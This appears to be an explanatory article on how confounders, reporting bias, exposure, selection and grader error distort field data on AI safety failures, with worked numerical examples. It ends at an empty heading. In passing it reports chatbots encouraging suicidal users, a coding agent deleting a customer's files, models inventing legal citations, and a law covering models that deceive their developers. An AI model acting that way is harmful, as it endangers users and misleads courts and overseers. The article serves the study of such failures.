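# Confounded explanations in field data on AI safety failures

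## What field data record and what it means for a trait to cause a failure

Field data are records of AI systems in real use, such as conversation logs, user complaints and incident reports, rather than test results. Some describe safety failures, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user or a coding agent deleting a customer's files. Analysts usually sort the failures by a trait of the case, such as the user's language, the user group or the domain of use, and often find many more failures in one category than in another. If failures are more common in Swahili, among teenagers or on medical questions, the trait itself may be the cause. But the cause may instead be something else that tends to occur with the trait, in which case statisticians call the explanation based on the trait confounded.

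### Who keeps the records

Provider logs come from the companies that build or deploy a system, and they mark only what the company's monitors recognise. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which automated classifiers screen inputs and outputs, slower monitors re-examine whatever the classifiers flag, and staff periodically review the stored logs. It cites a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. That study covers a wider category than safety failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, points out that a company also finds more violations when it invests more in detection.

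User complaints cover only problems that someone noticed and reported. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI misbehaviour that users described in posts on X, lists some of the people this leaves out: developers under confidentiality rules, people without the technical knowledge to recognise odd behaviour, and anyone without an X account.

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw mostly on news coverage, so they leave out what no journalist wrote about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which used 1,901 such incidents, warns that they over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms like growing dependency rarely produce a single event to report, and that no child's own account appears anywhere in its material. (An incident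 has to pass a whole series of filters to get in, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) pictures as a funnel.)

Companies file mandatory reports with an authority, and these reports leave out anything that falls short of the legal definition of a reportable incident. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened, which excludes near misses. California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

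Of these sources, only the provider logs also include uses in which nothing went wrong. Calculating a failure rate requires these uses, because the rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, the number of uses in which a failure could have occurred.

### Prediction and explanation

Suppose a bus company sorts a year of complaints about lateness and finds that passengers with paper tickets complain three times as often as those who use the phone app. The difference is real and will probably hold up next year. But the company sells paper tickets mainly in villages along one congested road, where buses run late whichever kind of ticket passengers hold. Moving the villagers to the app would cost money without making their buses any more punctual.

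Ticket type is good enough for prediction, so an inspector who wants to find late buses should look for paper tickets. An explanation has to meet a stricter standard because somebody will spend money based on it, and the money helps only if it goes to the mechanism, the process that produces the failure.

AI companies can make the same mistake with their own logs. Many run a router, software that sends each query to one of several models. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that if the router sends harder queries to the larger model, a plain comparison of logged outcomes can make the larger model look worse. A manager who trusted that comparison might retire the better model. More logs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

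A longer-running case comes from research on why language models predict some languages worse than others. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared agglutinative languages like Turkish with fusional languages like English. Agglutinative languages tend to add a separate piece to a word for each grammatical feature, while fusional languages tend to pack several features into one piece. Models did worse on the agglutinative languages. The gap remained in 1,989 single-language models, covering 252 languages, trained on matching numbers of tokens (the fragments that software called a tokeniser cuts text into), so at that point the type of language looked very much like a cause.

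They then tested whether tokenisers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places, whether tokenisers compress agglutinative languages badly, and whether the models had effectively seen less training data in those languages. They found no support for the first explanation and some for the second. The gap shrank most when they scaled the training data by each language's "byte premium", the extra storage it needs to express the same content. If they are right, the earlier comparisons held the wrong quantity constant. The explanation also affects the repair, since a team would redesign its tokeniser if it blamed word structure but collect more text if it blamed the data.

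Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, arguing that each of the three tests is itself confounded. The test of where tokenisers cut looked only at the boundary between stem and suffix, though agglutinative words have many more boundaries where a tokeniser can go wrong. The final comparison used prediction scores from models with different tokenisers and different test texts. The remaining gap had a p-value of 7.7%, which means the test failed to detect a difference, not that none exists. Data volume is therefore a better-supported explanation than word structure, but the question remains open.

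### The same case under two conditions

What would it take to settle it? The standard answer goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives it in its plainest form. Take one unit, which here can be a single message to a chatbot, and two conditions, say Swahili and English. Let Y be 1 if the reply is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The causal effect of Swahili, relative to English, on that message is

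Y(Swahili) − Y(English).

A trait's effect on a case is the difference between the outcome with that trait and the outcome the same case would have had with an alternative. For example, the effect of a message's language depends on how the model would have responded to the same message in another language. The user sent the message only once, in one language, so the log contains only one of the two outcomes. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

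He describes two ways around it. One is to assume that the unit stays the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off learns what the switch does, provided the bulb wasn't already flickering. The other is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on one, by exposing some units to one condition and some to the other. If chance decides which unit gets which condition, the difference between the two group averages equals the average causal effect. Conditions in a log are not randomly assigned. People who write in Swahili differ from people who write in English in where they live and what they ask, so the raw difference in failure rates combines the effects of those differences with any effect of language.

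Holland gives the example of a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. No one can ever see how the same pupil would have done on the old one. A chatbot is much more like a light switch, which can be tried in both positions. Anyone with access to the model can run the logged message again in another language, although a different reply may be due to randomness or an unannounced update rather than the language.

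### Confounders, mediators and colliders

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. An analyst needs to tell apart three arrangements of the trait, the failure and a third variable Z.

| Role of Z | Graph | Example | Effect of comparing only cases with the same Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Trait ← Z → Failure | The user's country influences both the language and the model on offer | Removes a false difference |
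| Mediator | Trait → Z → Failure | A router reads the language and picks a smaller model | Removes part of a real effect |
| Collider | Trait → Z ← Failure | Language and failure both influence whether a reviewer keeps the conversation | Creates a false difference |

The first two are easy to confuse. For example, a company might have a small model that fails on 10% of messages and a large one that fails on 2%, regardless of language. If the small model answers 80% of Swahili messages and 20% of English ones, and the large one answers the rest, the overall failure rate is 8.4% for Swahili and 3.6% for English, even though each model fails equally often in both languages.

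If the company serves the small model to certain countries, country is a confounder, and a user there who switched to English would not reduce their risk. If a router instead picks the model based on language, the choice of model is a mediator, and switching to English would cut the user's risk from 8.4% to 3.6%. The columns for language, model and outcome could be identical in the two logs, so telling the cases apart requires knowing how the system works.

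Colliders are less intuitive. Suppose 1,000 English and 1,000 Swahili conversations each include 100 failures. Reviewers keep half of the failures in each language. For comparison, they also keep 10% of the harmless English conversations but only 1% of the harmless Swahili ones, because few of the reviewers read Swahili. The resulting file has 50 failures among 140 English conversations (36%) and 50 among 59 Swahili ones (85%), even though the true rate was 10% in both languages.

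When the graph includes a mediator, a trait has both a total effect and a direct effect on failures. The total effect is the change in failures when the trait changes, by any route. The direct effect is the change that remains when the mediator is held fixed. In the company with the language-reading router, the total effect of Swahili is 4.8 percentage points and the direct effect is zero. The user cares about the total effect, since she gets the worse answer whatever the route. The engineer also needs the direct effect, because a value of zero suggests that the extra failures come from the router rather than from the large model's Swahili.

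The textbook case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) goes through it in detail. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places relative to the number of applicants. Department is a mediator here. Analysts can set the same department for everybody, as if all had applied to mathematics, and compare the sexes (the controlled direct effect). Or they can let each applicant keep the department she would have chosen anyway and change only the sex on the form (the natural direct effect).

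### Whether a trait can be a cause at all

The discussion so far assumes that sex, or a language, can be a cause. Holland denied that attributes can be causes, because he held that a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. He and Rubin summarized this position as "no causation without manipulation". Holland compares two sentences: "She did well on the exam because she was coached by her teacher" and "She did well on the exam because she is a woman." The first implies a comparison with how the same student would have done without coaching. The second, he argues, can only mean that women did better than men on average, since changing the attribute would make her a different unit.

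Applied strictly, that rule would exclude most of what people want to know about discrimination, and several authors have tried to soften it. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) defines the treatment as other people's perception of the trait rather than the trait itself. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) describes race as a bundle of elements, some of which researchers can vary. A study can then expose people to one racial cue, such as a name on a job application, or look within a single group at an element that differs between its members. Which element matters may vary by place. Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, cite findings that skin tone accounts for more economic variation than ethnic category in Haiti, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala.

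Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that some sticks in the bundle are part of what defines it. Belief in papal infallibility, for example, is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so an analyst can't treat it as an effect of Catholicism and hold it fixed while studying "Catholic" on its own. Individual Catholics may reject the belief, but a Catholic Church without it would be a different institution with different effects. They say the same of sex. People's view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means socially, so an analyst who holds department fixed to estimate a "direct effect of sex" has already removed part of what is being studied.

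Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, takes a middle position that seems the most useful for AI. He asks whether the trait can vary independently of everything else about the case. When an employer sees only a résumé, researchers can change just the name, and this works because the name signals race. When the employer meets the candidate, the list of signals (jokes, gestures, dress) has no clear end, and the causal question starts to lose its clear meaning. He also objects, with some justification, that the bundle account never explains how the parts relate to the bundle.

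A chatbot is usually closer to the résumé case, because it receives text and perhaps some account data, and a researcher can edit both. It also helps to treat the message, rather than the person, as the unit of analysis, since a message in Swahili could have been written in another language, whereas being a Swahili speaker is an attribute of the person.

### Language as a bundle

"In Swahili" still covers several things at once, and they come apart to different degrees.

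Script is the easiest trait to separate. Serbian speakers can write the same sentence in Cyrillic or Latin letters, and that choice alone changes how many bytes it takes. Tokenisation depends on both the script and the vocabulary a developer chose, so it is a property of the model as much as of the language. Training coverage (the amount and kind of text a model learned from) is one of the strongest predictors of performance across languages, according to the review *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), but it affects performance partly through tokenisation and the language of the prompt.

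Coverage is uneven even within a language. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent low, middle and high levels of available data. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili, although the ranking would predict a gradual decline in coverage from French to Hausa. A failure on a self-harm request in Swahili may therefore have a different mechanism from a failure on another kind of request in Swahili, and "low-resource language" is too coarse a label for either.

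Topic and location are only loosely tied to language. Swahili speakers may ask about different things than other users do, but any of them could ask about tax law. A user can also write in Swahili from London and get the model version and filters the company applies there.

The effect of culture is hard to separate from that of language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a method that turned harmful English prompts into versions in 60 languages, some merely translated and others with local references. The localised versions exposed failures that the translated ones missed, even though the language was the same, so culture seems to have an effect of its own. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal representations and found that literal and localised prompts were close together within a language, and that both were only weakly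 connected to the way the models represent harm in English. That suggests most of the effect comes from language, but the paper calls its evidence correlational, and a small internal difference could still change a model's response from refusal to compliance.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strongest for idiom and local reference. These are arguably part of what a language is, so if a translation strips them out, English is being compared with something few Swahili speakers would write. The objection matters much less for script or routing, since an engineer can replace a router, for example, without a theory of what Swahili is.

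### Where false patterns come from

A trait can be associated with failures in field data even when it has no effect on them. Failures in one group may be recorded while equally common failures in another are not. The grader (the person or model that labels an output as a failure) may misread one language more often than another. The groups may use the system for different things, and the one with the riskier requests will see failures more often on any model, which is why analysts adjust for the mix of uses before they compare rates. Two events may also happen at the same time by coincidence. If a company opens its service in Kenya in the week that it ships a faulty update, failures and Swahili messages will rise together.

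## How exposure and reporting produce false patterns in incident data

The number of incidents in a database is, on average, the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × reporting propensity

Reporting propensity is the probability that a failure that occurred enters the record. (Reports of failures that never happened would add a further term, but they are a kind of grading error.)

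Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 sessions a year in English and 200,000 in another language. Users report 20% of the failures in English but 2% in the other language, perhaps because the complaint form exists only in English.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Failures per 10,000 sessions | 1 | 3 |
| Failures | 100 | 60 |
| Share reported | 20% | 2% |
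| Reports | 20 | about 1 |
| Reports per million sessions | 20 | 6 |

If the company went by the raw count, it would assign its engineers to English, even though a session in the other language is three times as likely to fail. If reports arrive independently, the other language also has about a 30% chance of producing no reports that year.

Dividing by the number of sessions helps, but English still looks worse, with 20 reports per million sessions against 6 for the other group. English has 5 times as many sessions, and its failures are 10 times as likely to be reported, but its true failure rate is a third of the other group's. Dividing by sessions corrects only for the first difference, so it ranks the groups correctly only if the likelihood of reporting a failure differs between them by a smaller factor than the failure rates do. An analyst who doesn't know how likely each group is to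 report a failure can still calculate how unequal those likelihoods would have to be to produce the gap. Formal bounds for unmeasured bias are based on this idea.

### From a failure to a database entry

Reporting propensity is a product of several probabilities, one for each stage a harm must pass to enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues, in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, identify six stages. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. Someone must make a record that survives, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident.

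Small differences at each stage compound. If 80% of one group's failures pass each of six stages and 60% of another's do, 26% of the first group's failures reach the database but only 5% of the second's.

Mengesha and colleagues list biases of language, victim and sector that run across the stages. Their examples suggest that language matters most when reports enter the database. Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database, mostly by sending in news articles they happen to read, and 123 named people account for 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that in May 2024 seven submitter names (one of them "Anonymous") covered 70% of the incidents, and that the most common sources were British and American outlets such as the Guardian and the New York Times. A failure covered only by a Kenyan radio station is unlikely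 to get in, although some contributors now search foreign-language news with translation software.

Who the victim is affects whether a failure is recognised and reported in the first place. One of the paper's examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. A well-resourced victim who goes to the press or to court creates a record immediately.

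Sector affects whether a record exists and whether anyone is allowed to disclose it. Regulated industries have to keep and file records, while governments may suppress incidents related to terrorism. Sector also affects whether databases include a harm, because they define an incident as a single event. A sector where harm is slow will therefore look safer than one where it is sudden. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) gives a decline in people's critical thinking as an example of slow harm.

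### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, then comparing how fast each has grown. Their main case study concerns the number of conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm and chatbots encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

They first used a language model to find matching entries in the incident databases. In the AI Incident Database, it found two matches for 2024, each describing one suicide, and 12 for 2025, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Almost all of the increase in cases came from two entries. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. Both are composite reports, which describe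 a pattern rather than an event. Of the other matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and one was another composite report. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from eight to 77, but removing composites and duplicates left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

The total can change ten-thousandfold depending on how two entries are treated, which makes it useless for measuring a trend, so the paper used it only as a lower limit and based its estimate on usage data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gave roughly 4 million relevant US conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly in such conversations, the paper estimated a rate of about 60% until July 2025, falling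 to 8% by the end of the year. Multiplying the number of conversations by this rate gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

On these numbers, harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. The paper classifies the trend as "mitigating", with a weight of 59% after accounting for uncertainty, compared with 10% for "escalating" and 32% for no classification.

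Separating exposure from the rate of harm is sound, and it shows how the count of harms can rise while the rate falls. The evidence that the rate fell is weaker than the calculation suggests. The paper calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's percentages, so dividing harm by exposure returns those same percentages. They came from conversations that OpenAI had described as "challenging", which probably inflates the absolute figures. The paper also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which it acknowledges is doubtful for the character platforms popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent cases.

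### A test against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars allow a better test because California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and its autonomous mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports since January 2019 with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database.

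The same rules sorted each month of both series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. The monthly counts were also barely correlated (0.12). Shifting one series by up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation, so slow news coverage can't be the main reason for the mismatch.

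A search for abrupt changes in the level of each series also found five in the state's data and three in the database, of which only two coincided. More than half the months in the database had no incidents, whereas the state received at least one collision report every month. Part of the mismatch arises because the state counts minor scrapes, while journalists write about crashes they consider newsworthy. An analyst who had only the database could not detect this difference.

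The next step was to read the incident reports without using the state's data. This reading excluded Tesla's incidents, in which a human was supervising the car. It assumed that no company would make its cars more dangerous over time, so new incidents mostly reflected more driving. Three events stood out: the first California incident of the robotaxi company Waymo in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. The last two were six months and two months, respectively, from breaks in the state's data that the statistical search of the database had missed.

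That is weak evidence for expert reading. The readers were the same people who analysed the state's data, and the dates match only roughly. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they had recovered changes in the amount of driving rather than in risk. The mileage data should help with risk, but the decline they found in incidents per mile could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Federal reports show a clearer decline in the crash rate. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 autonomous vehicle crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but estimate that mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. However, the researchers had to extrapolate the 2025 mileage from company announcements, and neither rate accounts for road type.

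### When a trend survives the bias

Mengesha and colleagues defend imperfect records on the grounds that a constant bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. If journalists pick up 2% of failures in both years, a doubling of recorded incidents still means that failures doubled. The argument also applies to comparisons between groups. If reporting in each language is stable, the records can show whether failures are growing faster in Swahili or English sessions, though not which sessions fail more.

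The defence depends on a constant reporting propensity, which can change in several ways. The most obvious is through public attention. Three of the 12 self-harm matches in 2025 were safety tests, in which people deliberately looked for bad responses, and none of the 2024 matches were. The people who collect the data can also change. If a few volunteers supply most of a database, one of them leaving could look like an improvement in safety.

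Less obviously, a change in the mix of users can make the reported failure rate fall while the actual rate rises, even if reporting is stable within each group. Suppose sessions in the second of the two languages from the start of this section grow from 200,000 to 1,000,000, with every failure rate and reporting propensity unchanged. The overall failure rate rises by half, from 1.3 to 2 per 10,000 sessions, because a larger share of sessions is now in the language with the higher failure rate. Reports per million sessions fall from about 18 to 13, because a larger share of failures now occurs where hardly anyone reports them.

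Analysts can try to correct for changes in attention and exposure. For fraud and other incidents involving deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public attention, and the number of stars on deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub as a measure of exposure. With both corrections, the risk seemed to jump in March 2022, although the raw count surged only in 2023. The date held when they changed the model's settings. But they didn't test it with a different measure of exposure, and a star shows that a programmer liked a tool, not how many fakes people made with it.

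### Flagged conversations

Failures can't be divided by exposure when the file contains only conversations that someone flagged. Using the flagged conversations as the denominator instead can create a false association between the trait and the failure, because flagging is a collider, meaning that both the trait and the failure influence it.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations about medicine and 10,000 about cooking, and 1% of each go wrong. An automated filter catches 80% of the failures in each domain. It also flags 20% of the harmless medical conversations, because words like "overdose" trigger it, but only 1% of the harmless cooking conversations. In total, it flags 2,060 medical conversations and 179 cooking conversations, with 80 real failures in each group.

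The true failure rates in medicine and cooking are equal, but an analyst who counts flags will conclude that medicine is more than eleven times as risky as cooking. The share of flagged conversations that were real failures is 4% for medicine and 45% for cooking, so an analyst who compares those shares will conclude that cooking is more than eleven times as risky.

Selection doesn't always do this. If the filter had flagged harmless conversations at the same rate in both domains, the odds of failure in one domain relative to the other would have been the same in the file as in the full log. In general, the odds ratio in the file equals the true one multiplied by

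(a₁ × b₀) / (a₀ × b₁)

where a is the share of failures that enter the file, b is the share of harmless cases that do, and the subscripts stand for the two groups. For cooking relative to medicine that is (0.8 × 0.20) / (0.8 × 0.01) = 20. A company can estimate all four shares by having people review a random sample of the conversations that the filter passed over.

Data on cyberattacks seems to contain a similar false pattern. Verizon, a telecoms company, publishes an annual report on security incidents and on how many of them were breaches, meaning that data got out. Mengesha and colleagues note that in these reports, about 87% of recorded incidents at large financial organisations were breaches in one year and 96% in the next, compared with 28% and 34% for the financial sector as a whole. They think large institutions probably deal with harmless incidents internally and bring in outside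 investigators, who supply much of Verizon's data, mainly when data has been lost. Harmless incidents at these institutions would then be undercounted, which would make the institutions look worse at stopping attacks than they are.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings that cite non-existent cases are among the best-documented AI failures. The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about such filings, which had reached 2,203 matters by October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). In the United States, people without a lawyer account for most of the entries. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, counted 160 such cases in October 2025, compared with 114 involving lawyers. By June 2026 the American total was 1,058. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributes about 60% of the cases to people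 without a lawyer and about 40% to lawyers.

Whether self-represented people fail more often depends first on how many of them there are. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that self-represented people, excluding prisoners, filed 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year. Given that share, they appear in Charlotin's list about seven times as often per case as people with lawyers. But ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* puts their share of all new federal civil suits and appeals at about a third, which reduces the ratio to three. Accounting for state courts would lower the ratio further, because about a third of the American entries come from these courts and more people represent themselves there. Counting parties instead of cases would raise it, because the opponent of a self-represented person usually has a lawyer.

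The right denominator would be the number of filings prepared with AI, rather than any of these. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked for signs of AI drafting in self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in two large categories of case. Among complaints not written on a standard form, 13.9% showed such signs, after subtracting the false positives expected from older complaints. Nearly 70% of lawyers surveyed said they used AI in legal research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025). The two figures can't be compared directly, because one measures detectable drafting and the other measures reported use in research. If lawyers do use AI more, the gap per AI-assisted filing is wider than the gap per case.

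With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only cases where a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so a case is usually counted only if somebody notices the problem and a judge writes about it.

Invented case citations can go unnoticed by opposing lawyers. A 2025 federal appeals court ruling, published by FindLaw, describes a lawyer who cited two cases that never existed. The government's reply didn't mention this, and the lawyer moved to correct the record only after the court refused to decide the case on the briefs alone. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes another appeal, in which the judges themselves found that about half the cases in a lawyer's brief were invented or mislabelled. At the hearing, they asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed.

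Shah and Levy note that courts screen self-represented people's complaints for frivolous claims, so these filings may be checked more than others. But the AI mistakes in them may also be less likely to be recorded. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges have not been imposing large fines on self-represented people, and a judge who doesn't intend to punish anyone has less reason to write about the citations. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 54% of the others. A dismissal on other grounds can end a case before anyone looks up the citations.

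So the direction of the reporting bias is unknown, but self-represented people probably do file more invented citations per case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that people without lawyers have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that everyday wording may also lead models to invent more, though this is a conjecture. The 60% figure doesn't show how large the difference is.

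The growth of the list is just as hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in the earliest models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The number of court filings with invented citations increased throughout. Much of that increase must come from exposure, since Shah and Levy found AI-generated text in 1% of sampled federal complaints in 2023 and in 18% in early 2026. Newer models also put more citations into each document. UIC Law Library reports that at least one court has urged lawyers to flag such errors more diligently, so the share of errors that get reported is probably rising too.

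Whether state or federal courts appear to have the bigger problem also depends on which list is used. By June 2026 the legal research service Westlaw had marked 797 American decisions as discussing invented citations, 19% of them from state courts. State courts made up about 32% of Charlotin's entries at the time.

AI failures are unusually likely to be caught in law, which could explain why the field looks unusually prone to them. Filings are usually public, opposing lawyers are paid to attack them, anyone with a database can look up a citation, and a judge may publish the result. An invented source in a consultant's report or a school's policy document gets no comparable scrutiny. Without an estimate of how many such errors go unnoticed elsewhere, we can't conclude from court cases that AI does worse in law than in other fields.

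To compare lawyers and self-represented people more fairly, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from each group, whether or not anyone had complained. Software could do some of the checking. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested found 84% of the errors they had planted in legal briefs, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false, so people would still have to look up each citation it flagged.

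## Graders and translations that err more for some groups

A company that stores every conversation avoids the problem of unreported failures, but it still needs a grader to decide which conversations went wrong. The grader is usually another language model, because people can't read millions of transcripts. If the grader makes more mistakes in one group than in another, which statisticians call differential measurement error, the measured failure rates can differ even when the true rates are the same.

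### From grading error to a gap

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it labels as failures, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it labels as harmless. The failure rate in its output is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

where the first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms.

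Suppose 5% of conversations fail in each of two languages, English and Swahili, and the grader catches 90% of the failures in each. It also wrongly flags 1% of the English conversations that didn't fail and 6% of the Swahili ones, perhaps because it misclassifies unfamiliar idioms as threats.

| Share of all conversations | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 5% | 5% |
| Failures the grader catches | 4.5% | 4.5% |
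| False alarms | 0.95% | 5.7% |
| Observed failure rate | 5.5% | 10.2% |

Swahili now looks almost twice as dangerous as English. The distortion is worse when failures are rare, because false alarms come from the harmless majority. If the true rate were 0.1% in both languages, the same grader would report 1.1% for English and 6.1% for Swahili, nearly all of it false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about rare violations on online platforms. Unequal sensitivity has a milder effect in the opposite direction. If specificity were 99% in both languages but the grader caught only 60% of Swahili failures, the observed Swahili rate at the earlier failure rate would be 4.0%, and Swahili would look safer than English.

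*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that the false gap depends on how much the grader's signed error, meaning false alarms minus missed failures, differs between groups. The grader's overall accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the size of the gap. In the example, the signed error is 0.45 percentage points for English and 5.2 for Swahili, and the difference accounts for the whole gap. Even a fairly inaccurate grader can distort a rate only slightly. The grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) made 24 errors, but 8 were false alarms and 16 were misses, so the estimated rate shifted by only 4 points. An analyst who compares languages within each domain needs the errors to cancel within every combination of language and domain. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states this condition for any set of variables under study.

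### Recovering the true rate

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Swahili this gives (0.102 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.042 / 0.84, or 5%.

In practice nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity in advance, so people have to label a sample that the grader has also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how the size of that sample affects the result. When the grader has labelled so many conversations that their number no longer matters, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

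[(1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp) / m₀ + t² × se(1 − se) / m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

where t is the true rate, se the sensitivity, sp the specificity, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless and failed conversations that people have labelled.

If people label 50 failures in each language, they also need to label about 115 harmless conversations in English and about 740 in Swahili to estimate each rate to within 2 percentage points (with 95% confidence). The difference between the two rates is then uncertain by about 2.8 points. They should choose the conversations without looking at the grader's verdicts, because a sample of flagged conversations contains none of the failures the grader missed.

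That is a lot of reading, and at some point it is better to drop the grader and use only the human labels. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, adding the grader to a given number of human labels makes the estimate more precise in English but less precise in Swahili. They also tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human votes between pairs of replies. None was accurate enough there to improve on human labels alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

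Measuring the grader's error rates only in English and reusing them for other languages saves money but can bias the comparison. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the failure rate changes, but only if the grader is as likely as before to recognise a real failure and to clear a harmless case. That condition is in doubt when the language changes. Applying the English error rates to the Swahili log gives a "corrected" rate of 10.3%, which widens the false gap from 4.8 points to 5.3.

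Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same shortcut across models instead of languages. The correction divides any mismatch in the grader's accuracy between models by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so a weak grader magnifies the error. In one test on exam questions, the shared correction gave a confident estimate that the better of two models was worse. Fiedler recommends first measuring the grader's accuracy separately for each model, which removes much of the saving.

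Even separate samples fail if they are tiny. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. There is also nothing to correct if a grader flags nothing, as happened in one data set in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents handling transactions.

### A corrected mathematics benchmark

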